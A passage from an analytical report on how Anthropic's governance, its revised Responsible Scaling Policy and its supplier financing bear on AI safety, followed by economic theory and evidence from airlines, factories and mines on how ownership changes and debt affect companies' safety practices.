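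The rules for ending the trust are stricter. Under the charter that preceded the offering, Anthropic could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and the votes of large majorities in several classes of shareholders. The trust's agreement provides another route. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. The company called this a failsafe because the design was experimental.

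Anthropic kept the trust agreement private until October 2026, when it filed the agreement with its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Frazier stresses that any change would need the agreement of many parties. Both can be right, because the most important of those parties work at Anthropic. Outside investors can't remove the trust by themselves, which protects it from a hostile shareholder campaign, but it has much less protection if the founders and staff come to see it as an obstacle.

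No outside authority has a role at Anthropic like that of the attorneys general who supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. Anthropic and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the public can't.

### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's structure as "novel". It has five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
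|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Together, 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect three directors | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |

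Class N here is the reverse of OpenAI's class of the same name, which gives the nonprofit its control of the board.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote. The founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. If most of them can't agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. They lose this voting power once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so a bidder would need at least two elections to replace most of the directors.

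These are strong takeover defenses, and DeepMind's founders never had comparable protection. A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share without gaining control of the company. A friendly merger would normally need approval from the board, where the trust fills most of the seats, and then from shareholders, where the founders hold a majority of the votes.

Like OpenAI's conditions, however, the structure might not prevent a license-and-hire deal. The old charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. Employees also lose their Class E votes if they join a rival, so a competitor could not gain influence over Anthropic by hiring its staff.

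Anthropic reminded investors that, as a public benefit corporation (PBC), it must weigh its mission and the interests of the people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' financial interests. A director who delays a profitable model for safety reasons therefore has a good legal defense against shareholders who complain. Under Delaware law, holders of at least $2 million of a listed PBC's stock can sue over a failure to balance these interests, but the law gives directors wide discretion.

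Mowshowitz notes passages on how Anthropic does not fully maximize profit, but thinks the company plays down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow frontier development unless the whole industry does. He also finds a business plan that depends on using AI to improve AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals if it fails at this. That should concern anyone relying on its safety policy, since labs write these policies partly to address the danger of AI that improves itself.

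It is also unclear who would stop a dangerous release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. In October, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust. But Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus that sends release decisions to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

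### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. According to the 2023 text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safeguards. This obligation applied regardless of what rivals did, although the company could amend the policy.

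Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, instead separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. Anthropic itself promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without having to stop development, and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of them with outside review. An appendix on competitors keeps a narrower version of the pause, under which Anthropic will delay development if it believes that it has a significant lead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

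The new version is better in some ways. Outsiders learn more from regular risk reports than from a statement of whether a model has reached a level. But Anthropic now judges whether both conditions for a delay are met, and a company in a close race can nearly always doubt that its lead is significant.

Anthropic argued mainly that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited problems with the old policy. The policy's tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had not produced the public agreement about risk that the company had hoped for. Its highest levels also called for security against the most capable governments, which Anthropic did not think one company could achieve without help.

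Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who followed the policy closely saw the revision as a broken promise, and that some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Defenders answer that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. The critics have the stronger case on one point, which is how employees described the policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that it "binds them to a mast", as Ulysses had his crew do so that he could not steer toward the sirens. If that is accurate, Anthropic's staff encouraged people to rely on a stronger promise than the company had written.

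The defenders are right that a promise no rival had matched was becoming harder to keep. Nobody has tested whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made things worse. That depends on how far ahead the company was, and on whether a pause by a leading lab would have shamed others or pushed governments to act.

### Why the policy changed

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the change to Anthropic's pause commitment. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Other labs had moved in the same direction, including OpenAI, which added a similar allowance for rivals' conduct to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

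Doubts about the old policy probably mattered too, since a company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had little reason to add risk reports and outside reviewers. But those additions take staff time, whereas Anthropic could lose its market position by pausing, so adding them doesn't show that the company would have accepted a more burdensome constraint.

The evidence that a need for capital led Anthropic to drop its pause promise is circumstantial. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round earlier in February and submitted its draft prospectus a little over three months after the revision. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to drop a promise it might break, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But no public document shows that an investor asked for the change, whereas OpenAI's investors wrote a deadline for restructuring into their terms.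 The trust's formal power over Anthropic's board also grew in the month the company dropped the promise, which is the opposite of what investors seeking control would want.

Government pressure is the weakest explanation. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic in the same weeks, but over its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic kept those limits and sued after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. In August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). If Anthropic had been giving way to the government, it would more likely have dropped the limits the Pentagon opposed. The government may still have influenced the decision indirectly, since Anthropic had hoped that regulation would eventually bind its rivals to similar rules.

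The policy's published versions show exactly what changed, and the charter shows who had the power to stop it. Neither shows what the directors and trustees argued in private, or whether they would have made the same choice without an offering ahead. The public learned about the delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee only through its chair's testimony in a trial, and Anthropic has had no such trial. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, includes a commentary from the trust. The trustees could use future reports to record disagreements, though the company chooses how to measure the progress it reports.

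Anthropic's later conduct complicates the critics' case. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, a few weeks after a filing that Mowshowitz had read as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. The pause covered releases and not all development, but Anthropic had no formal duty to pause, and its shares had just become easy for unhappy investors to sell.

### Suppliers who lend, invest and compete

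Anthropic mostly rents the chips and data centers it needs to build models, and several of the companies that provide them also finance it. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, and Google owned 13.4%. The private sale in November raised $26 billion from Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. All their new shares are Class N, so none of these companies gained a vote on the board.

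Their contracts give them a different kind of influence. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the agreements that Anthropic filed with its prospectus:

- Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% for notes issued while Anthropic is in breach.
- Google can make up to $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.

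AMD had also agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid half of that early, in the November sale, as Zinner reports.

Google's terms matter most for safety. If Anthropic held back a profitable model long enough to miss a revenue target, it could lose financing as well as sales, even if no one at Google objected to the delay. Anthropic redacted the targets in the public version, so outsiders can't tell how long a delay would cause it to miss one. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

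For now, Anthropic could refuse a supplier's demands. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, and its cash and the offering's proceeds would cover that more than three times over. But its total commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, come to roughly $900 billion, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's level of $16.8 billion. Anthropic has to keep growing quickly to pay for capacity it has already ordered, and a year's delay for safety would be far more expensive than a month's.

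Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its rivals. Google sells Gemini, and SpaceX, which rents two data centers to Anthropic, sells Grok. Either party can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026). SpaceX is unlikely to leave suddenly because it would lose a large part of its revenue. If it did, Anthropic would have three months to find computing capacity elsewhere for both safety testing and paying customers.

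## Economic theory: why promises weaken when owners or finances change

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all rewrote their safety policies under several pressures at once, so their histories can't show how much each contributed. Economists have modeled these pressures one at a time, mostly in work from the 1970s to the 1990s on airlines, steel mills and other ordinary companies. These models specify what has to be true for a promise to hold.

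### Breach of trust

Companies make many promises that they never put in a written contract. If a firm's managers usually look after long-serving staff, a young employee may accept modest pay and learn skills that are useful only at that firm. Economists call this an implicit contract, which people rely on even though no court would enforce it.

In a hostile takeover, a bidder buys a company against its managers' wishes. Shleifer and Summers (1988), in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, argued that a bidder can profit by breaking the company's implicit contracts. Their argument has five steps:

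1. Nobody can write down everything a firm will need from its staff and suppliers, so firms rely on implicit contracts.
2. People accept such contracts only if they trust the managers. Shareholders therefore gain by choosing managers who keep their word even when it costs money, and by making them hard to remove.
3. Some promises later become a burden. An older worker may earn more than she now produces because the firm underpaid her when she was young.
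4. The old managers won't break these promises. A bidder who never made them can buy the firm, replace the managers and stop paying.
5. The firm is then worth more to its owners, so the bidder can afford to offer shareholders more than the market price.

Their main example is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. Icahn paid $300 million to $400 million more than the airline's earlier market value. Lower pay for pilots, machinists and flight attendants saved at least $200 million a year. They valued these savings at $600 million in total, after subtracting the shares and profits the staff received in return. They admitted that the case fits their theory imperfectly, since TWA's managers had resisted Icahn to save their own jobs.

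They also explained why a buyer would look at payroll first. In a firm with a payroll of $70 and a profit of $10, overpaying staff by 5% costs $3.50 a year and cuts the firm's value by 35%. Putting half its profits into projects worth only half their cost would cut its value by less, about 25%.

The largest costs at a frontier lab are computing power and time. Dismissing the two or three people who worked on safety at xAI would have saved almost nothing. It is expensive to keep a promise like OpenAI's to give one team a fifth of its computing power, or a promise to delay a release. If Shleifer and Summers are right, a buyer will target expensive promises and leave alone cheap ones, such as publishing a framework.

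Safety promises differ from wage promises in who loses when a company breaks them. A TWA flight attendant knew her pay had fallen and could quit. Most of the people who benefit when a lab tests its models for biological weapons risks have never heard of the testing, and have nothing to withhold if it stops. A closer comparison is Youngstown, Ohio, where the local steelmaker changed hands twice and laid off thousands. House prices there fell 23% in one year, though other mills were also cutting jobs. Shleifer and Summers stress that the homeowners' losses did not become gains for shareholders. Likewise, a lab's owner might save a few months of testing while exposing the public to an expected loss much larger than the owner's savings.

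The theory is about hostile bids, but the leaders of DeepMind, Inflection and xAI all agreed to their deals. Managers in a friendly sale can bargain for the promises they care about and stay on to defend them, as DeepMind's founders did. That protection lasts only while the managers have the final say, and at DeepMind, Google had it after 2014. Shleifer and Summers also doubted that friendly buyers were so different from hostile ones. They cite Lawrence Tisch, who rescued the broadcaster CBS and then dismissed hundreds of employees.

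They argue that trust depends on managers who can keep their jobs when a bidder appears. Anthropic's founders have that security because they hold 50.1% of the votes. But managers who are safe from bidders can still change their minds, as when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment under the leaders who had made it.

One firm's broken promises can also affect firms that have broken none, because their workers start to expect the same. Those workers may then demand written terms or higher pay up front. After twelve years of relying on trust, some DeepMind staff want a written collective agreement that includes a right to refuse projects.

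### Were the promises worth keeping?

The usual reply is that takeovers raise a company's value because the new managers run it better. Bhide (1988) found that hostile takeovers had only two significant consequences. They reversed earlier expansion into unrelated businesses and moved some businesses from public to private ownership. His analysis suggested that both were good for the economy. Some staff accept this view. An employee of Trans Union, which changed hands in the 1980s, called the company "fat, dumb and happy" and thought it had deserved to be bought.

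Oliver Williamson made a more specific objection in a comment printed with the chapter by Shleifer and Summers. He suggested that managers in protected industries overpay staff because they want a quiet life. When deregulation or imports bring competition, a tougher management team takes over and cuts pay, and customers eventually get lower prices. On this view, the earlier managers paid high wages to avoid labor disputes, so cutting those wages broke no promise.

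Bengt Holmström asked why shareholders would need a bidder to break a company's promises, since they could replace the trustworthy managers they had chosen. He answered that scattered shareholders find it hard to act together, and that managers who have always given in can't convince anyone that they are tough, while a raider already has a reputation for toughness. Holmström doubted the simpler explanation that a bidder loses no reputation by breaking promises it never made. That explanation seems more plausible for safety pledges than he allowed. Microsoft has suffered no visible harm from hiring away the leaders who had promised that a safety team could block Inflection's launches.

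Some safety promises were probably wasteful, such as Anthropic's inconclusive tests and xAI's lax honesty threshold. A new owner who dropped a useless test and spent the money on monitoring would break a promise but make the models safer.

This argument can justify particular cuts, but it is a weak defense of cuts in general. Dropping a useful test saves a buyer as much as dropping a useless one that costs the same, so economists can't tell from a rise in the lab's value which kind the buyer dropped. With wages, they can at least look for offsetting losses in workers' later pay, but the loss from a missing safety test may not appear for years, if ever.

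### Who decides what "adequate" means

A buyer may be able to weaken a lab's safety practices without breaking any promise, because most safety policies leave a lot open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as holding the residual rights. In its example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer and then wants more. If the contract does not cover a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do one.

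Suppose a lab's policy forbids the release of a model without "adequate safeguards" against helping to make biological weapons. Someone has to decide which tests to run, how hard the testers should try to defeat the safeguards, and whether a filter that stops 95% of attempts is good enough. The founders or their appointees make these decisions until the lab is sold, when the buyer's appointees take over. Without changing the policy's wording, the new appointees could approve a model that the founders would have held back. Hart makes the general point in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that when one firm buys another, the buyer's owner holds the residual control rights over both.

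An owner has less to define when a commitment uses numbers, so it mattered that xAI replaced its published thresholds with the word "acceptable." There is still some freedom with a number, because someone chooses the test that produces it. OpenAI's management had even more freedom with its "Critical" safeguards standard, which it wrote only when it needed one.

Grossman and Hart explain why it is hard to believe a buyer who offers to leave safety decisions to the old team. The owner's residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to specify in advance, so the owner can't commit to intervening only in certain cases. That may be why DeepMind's managers spent years asking for a separate legal structure when they already had Google's promises. Such a structure could have moved some of the residual rights to someone else.

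Their formal model has two periods. In the first, the managers of two firms each put effort into the relationship. In the second, someone makes the decisions that the contract couldn't cover. The managers can still bargain then, so they reach the outcome that is best for the two of them together, whoever owns the assets. Ownership determines how they split the gain, and therefore how much effort each finds worthwhile in the first period. A purchase strengthens the buyer's incentive to invest and weakens the seller's. The important assumption for safety is that everyone affected can bargain. If the public bears part of the risk but can't take part in the bargaining, the buyer and the lab can reach a deal that is very good for both of them but bad overall.

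Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, extended the model to employees. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to a tycoon who entertains on board. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon, and a three-way split gives him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with him alone, gets 120, and learns it. Employees therefore tend to invest in skills that are valuable to whoever controls the asset they need.

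If a safety researcher spends a year learning how to find hidden flaws in one lab's models, much of that skill is worth little without access to the models. She therefore has reason to do the kind of safety work the lab's owner values. That could mean better security under an owner who cares about preventing theft, or quicker reviews under one who cares mainly about speed.

Hart and Moore also argued that an owner can dismiss particular workers, while an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. A cloud provider or investor who dislikes a lab's slow safety reviews has to threaten to end the entire relationship, which would be expensive for both sides, whereas an owner can remove the reviewers and keep the models.

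The same reasoning applies to cost cutting. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny compared government employees with private contractors, using prisons as an example. Private contractors have more reason both to improve quality and to cut costs, and they typically cut too far because they ignore the loss of quality that no contract can specify. If something similar holds for labs, a move from nonprofit to investor control should speed up improvements that customers pay for and create pressure to cut safety work that is hard to measure.

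Economists have disputed the foundations of this theory. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that people who can foresee what an outcome will be worth to them may be able to write contracts that work as well as complete ones, even when they can't describe the outcome in advance. According to VoxEU, this argument led Hart to change his research agenda radically. Holmström (1999), in *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, objected that Hart and Moore's model, taken literally, explains why individuals own assets but not why firms do. The objection matters for a lab inside Google or Microsoft, where a salaried executive with a career to protect defines "adequate".

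Neither objection seriously weakens the narrower claim about safety policies. Maskin and Tirole's contracts require the affected people to sign them, but the public signs no contract with the company. Whichever theory of the firm is best, management interprets the company's voluntary policy.

### Debt and the temptation to gamble

Heavy debt can also make a lab more reckless, even if its owners don't change. Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared owning a heavily indebted firm to playing poker with borrowed money and only a small stake of one's own. If a gamble succeeds, the owners keep whatever is left after a fixed repayment, but if it fails, the lenders bear most of the loss.

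Suppose a lab has a new model. If it tests the model thoroughly before release, the lab will be worth $7 billion. If it releases the model at once, the lab is equally likely to be worth $12 billion or $1 billion, an average of $6.5 billion. Creditors are paid first, and the owners keep the rest.

| Lab's debts | Owners get from testing | Owners get on average from immediate release | Creditors get from testing | Creditors get on average from immediate release |
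|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

With no debt, the owners prefer to test. If the company owes 8, testing leaves them nothing, because all 7 goes to the creditors. Releasing immediately gives them 4 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 2 on average. The owners therefore prefer to release, even though the creditors lose 2.5 on average and the company as a whole loses 0.5.

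The owners' preference changes when debts reach 2, while the lab is still worth far more than it owes. A lab with debts of 3 that tested its model could repay everyone and keep 4, but its owners would still do better by skipping the tests. So owners can be tempted to skip tests well before financial distress. Bank loans aren't the only debts that matter. Any fixed obligation that ranks ahead of the owners has a similar effect, including long contracts for computing power and the notes that Anthropic can issue to Broadcom for chips.

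None of these figures includes harm to the public. Suppose an untested release has a 1 in 10 chance of causing 20 in damage to other people, or 2 on average. Immediate release is then worth 4.5 to society as a whole, compared with 7 for testing. Owners with no debt make the right choice, but only because testing is worth 0.5 more to them. If losing customers to rivals during the tests reduced the company's value to 6, even these owners would release immediately. Paying off a lab's debts therefore removes the owners' incentive to take risks at creditors' expense, but not their incentive to take risks at the public's expense.

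Jensen and Meckling point out that lenders will pay less for a firm's bonds if they expect its owners to gamble. The owners therefore bear the cost, which gives them a reason to accept covenants, such as limits on further borrowing. But covenants that removed the problem completely would have to cover most of the firm's decisions, and the lenders would practically be running the company. The covenants would also protect lenders rather than the public, since a lender has little reason to forbid a risk that falls only on others.

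Reputation is another restraint. Diamond's *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets* found that borrowers with good records have less reason to choose excessively risky projects. But reputation takes time to work, and may at first have no effect on borrowers with short credit histories. Frontier labs are young companies, and OpenAI still has no credit rating from the major agencies.

A company can also sacrifice its reputation for safety to save money. Skipping a test saves money now, while the damage to its reputation comes later, when customers or regulators notice. A firm that may not exist by then will care less about that damage. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a firm's promises of quality less credible. Matsa (2011), in *Running on Empty?*, found a similar pattern in supermarkets, where heavy debt led to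 more products being out of stock.

But the effect can reverse when a firm's assets would sell for a lot in liquidation. This is probably because a debt-free owner can cheat customers, close the firm and keep the money from selling its assets, whereas in an indebted firm that money goes to the creditors. The exception applies more to xAI, which built data centers it can rent out or sell, than to Anthropic, which mostly rents its chips. A lab's other main assets are its models, which go out of date quickly, and its staff, who can leave.

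Economists have also argued that outside finance can help maintain quality. *Product Market Efficiency* models a firm that could secretly cut quality. If outside investors hold short-term claims, they get most of the gain from the cut while the firm bears the damage to its reputation, so the firm has less reason to make it. This would protect the public only if cuts in safety eventually damaged the lab's reputation, and some cuts never come to light.

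Debt may affect competitors too. Brander and Lewis, in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, showed that debt can make a firm compete more aggressively, since its owners ignore the outcomes in which it goes bankrupt. Its rivals have the same reason to borrow, and when they all do, they all produce more than they would without debt. If AI labs behave this way, borrowing across the industry could shorten the time every lab spends on testing.

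### Why a sale might make a lab safer

The same theory can support the opposite prediction. In Grossman and Hart's model, a purchase is better when the buyer's investment matters more than the seller's. Protecting model weights from a hostile government may be such a case. Anthropic didn't think one company could do this without help, but a buyer like Google already defends a global network against such attackers.

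A rich buyer also has more to lose. In the example above, suppose courts make the company pay for any harm it causes. A buyer with plenty of other assets would face the full average cost of 2, so immediate release would be worth only 4.5 to it, and it would choose to test even if competition had reduced the value of testing to 6. Liability would have much less effect on the lab with debts of 8. Its owners have at most 4 to lose, so the risk of a lawsuit lowers their average gain from immediate release only from 2 to 1.8, which is still more than the zero they get from testing.

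This argument works only if victims can collect from the buyer. Shareholders, including parent companies, normally don't have to pay a company's debts, so a buyer that keeps the lab in a separate subsidiary may risk only the subsidiary's assets. The mother who sued Character.AI also named Google as a defendant, but winning a case is much harder than naming a defendant. Proving that a particular model caused a particular disaster would be harder still.

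A rich owner can pay for more safety work but may choose not to, as happened at xAI before its sale. More money also pays for larger and more dangerous models, so the net effect on safety depends on how the owner divides the money between the two.

By the same logic, a lab with no money may be less dangerous, since it can't pay for large training runs. Inflection stopped competing at the frontier after most of its team left. This argument is convincing for future models but much weaker for existing ones, which the lab still holds with fewer people to guard them. It could sell those models, or publish them to attract attention. Its researchers can also build the next model somewhere else, as Stability AI's did.

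### Evidence that would tell these accounts apart

| Explanation | What to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of trust | Expensive promises go soon after the leaders who made them lose control; cheap ones survive | The same leaders drop the promises with no sale in sight |
| Better management | The lab drops promises but moves the money to other safety work, and incidents don't rise | The savings go into faster releases, and incidents rise |
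| Residual control | The policy's text stays the same, but the lab approves models with test results it would once have rejected | Vague clauses hold up as well as precise ones |
| Debt and distress | Safety work shrinks as cash runs down, before any sale, and recovers with new funding | Cuts come while investors are competing to fund the lab |
| A rich buyer improves safety | Safety staff and security grow after the sale, most of all where the buyer itself is liable | Independent labs improve just as much over the same period |

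Some of this evidence already exists. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment, with the founders in charge and investors eager, counts against both breach of trust and distress as explanations of that change. It fits Williamson's account better, since he expected cuts to follow stronger competition. xAI's tiny safety team also dates from a month in which the company raised $20 billion, so distress is a poor explanation there too. Airlines offer a clearer example of what distress looks like. Their service got worse when they were in financial trouble and better again in bankruptcy, according to *How do firm financial conditions affect product quality and pricing?*

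Residual control is the hardest explanation to test, because it predicts a change in judgments rather than in documents. Researchers would need the same lab's test results and release decisions from before and after a sale, ideally with an outside evaluator running the same tests both times. Distress is becoming easier to study now that Anthropic and SpaceX have to report their cash every quarter. But neither has to publish how many people work on safety or how much computing power they get, so outsiders can't tell whether safety work shrinks when cash runs low.

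## Statistical evidence from other industries on distress, new owners, safety and staff

American airlines have reported their finances and accidents to the government for decades, and many American employers must log workplace injuries. Economists can therefore check whether these companies become less safe when they run short of money or change owners, which nobody can yet do for AI labs. Most of their studies have found that a shortage of money makes companies less safe, but the results on new owners conflict.

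### Airline profits and accidents

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents in the following year. Accidents were events that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its foreign routes, and general improvement in aviation over time.

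An airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation in Rose's data) could expect 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. To test whether good management explained both profits and safety, Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, and the link became stronger. The same airline tended to have more accidents after its less profitable years than after its more profitable ones.

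The effect was strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She saw the same pattern in reported incidents, which are hazards that did not end in an accident. One extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, while large airlines reported slightly more incidents when profits rose. Rose suggested that the difference may arise because the aviation regulator watches the largest airlines more closely, or because they can raise money more easily.

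The main weakness of her study is that accidents are rare. The average airline had 1.35 a year and a fatal one about every six years, so even with 30 years of records, her main estimate fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Her estimates for separate groups of airlines were even less certain.

Later work by Peter Madsen complicates her result. He studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% departure from the target was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines close to their target were the most likely to have an accident, perhaps because small savings could still decide whether they met it. Madsen doubted that managers consciously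 cut safety spending to meet a profit target.

If his finding also holds for AI labs, a revenue target may be riskier for safety than a loss. Anthropic's funding from Google can depend on such targets, so the company would be under the most pressure to release a model early if it were slightly short of one.

Phillips and Sertsios found in a 2013 study that airlines' service, measured by mishandled bags and late arrivals, worsens in financial distress and recovers in bankruptcy. Lost luggage is common enough to avoid the problem of small numbers, but few airlines go bankrupt, so the evidence for the recovery rests on a small number of cases. One plausible reason for the recovery is that an American bankruptcy court stops creditors from collecting for a while, which leaves cash for running the business. Passengers also notice a missing bag the same day, and an airline that hopes to survive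 has to win them back, but it has less reason to fix problems that passengers can't see.

### Debt, injuries and recalls

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matches government injury records for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 American companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. The sample had about four injuries a year for every 100 employees.

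A company whose debt-to-assets ratio was 22 percentage points higher, again one standard deviation, had 5.6% more injuries the following year and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day. These effects are modest, but larger than earlier estimates of how much a safety inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries. Injuries were related to a company's past debt but not to its future debt, which makes it less likely that accidents caused the borrowing.

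Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to value. Companies don't usually track what they spend on it. But debt and injuries could also rise together for other reasons. Heavy machinery makes good collateral for a loan and also injures people. A fast-growing company has inexperienced, overworked staff and constantly needs cash. The growth explanation would fit a frontier lab well, since its safety problems might come from rapid growth even if it had all the money it wanted.

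To get around this, they looked for events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to injuries:

- A 2004 law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for those with foreign earnings.
- Credit markets seized up in August 2007, which hurt companies with a lot of debt due in the next year.
- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008 and then fell to the $40s. Oil producers that also owned other businesses had more or less money to spend on them.

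Cohn and Wardlaw used difference-in-differences for the first two events. Suppose that factories whose owners got the tax windfall went from 5 injuries per 100 workers to 4, while similar factories whose owners got nothing went from 5 to 4.8. The second group's fall of 0.2 is roughly what would have happened anyway, so researchers credit the windfall with the other 0.8. The method works only if injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the windfall. Nobody can observe that, but Cohn and Wardlaw checked whether the groups' injury rates had moved together in earlier years and paired each affected factory with a similar unaffected one.

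All three events broadly supported the same conclusion, especially at companies with more debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The oil comparison covers only 19 companies, and in all three events the affected workplaces differed from the others at the start. Matching reduces these differences but can't eliminate them. Still, for hidden factors to explain the results, they would have had to bias them in the same direction in three unrelated events.

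An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt committed fewer violations of safety rules, the opposite of what one would expect from these results. Cohn and Wardlaw note that its sample was small, and add that a company short of money can cut safety in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule. Likewise, a frontier lab with a vague safety framework could halve the time it gives its testers and still comply with every clause.

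When a company breaks a condition of its loan, its lenders gain more power over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries then rise, and attributes this to the lenders' demands for lower costs. Earlier research had mostly stressed the benefits of lenders monitoring companies. Breaking a loan condition is already a sign of trouble, though, so it is hard to be sure how much of the rise comes from the lenders and how much from the trouble.

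Debt is also associated with product failures. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or closer to distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Like Cohn and Wardlaw, they studied the financial crisis, and found more recalls at companies with more debt due when it began. They also studied two sudden industry-wide drops in cash flow. Recalls are an imperfect measure of faults, because they happen only when someone finds a fault and acts on it. The companies most desperate for cash have the most reason to hide faults, so the true effect could be larger than the recalls show.

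More money doesn't always make companies safer, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) examines American metal mines, where world prices can jump for reasons no single mine controls. Mines had substantially more injuries and broke more safety rules when the price of their metal rose, but injuries fell when a mine got extra cash without a reason to dig faster. A high price gives a mine more money for safety but also makes every hour taken from mining for safety more expensive, and the second effect was usually stronger.

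The mining result may be the most relevant of these to the leading labs in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI look something like a mine in a price boom, when a month's delay costs more than ever, and not much like a small airline skipping maintenance. More capital would help with safety work that only needs money, such as hiring security staff or buying computing power for tests, but it would do little for safety work that takes time, such as a pause in development.

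### Private equity in nursing homes and hospitals

Most of the recent evidence on new owners comes from American health care, where private equity funds have bought many businesses. These funds usually borrow much of the money they use to buy a company and aim to sell it at a profit within several years.

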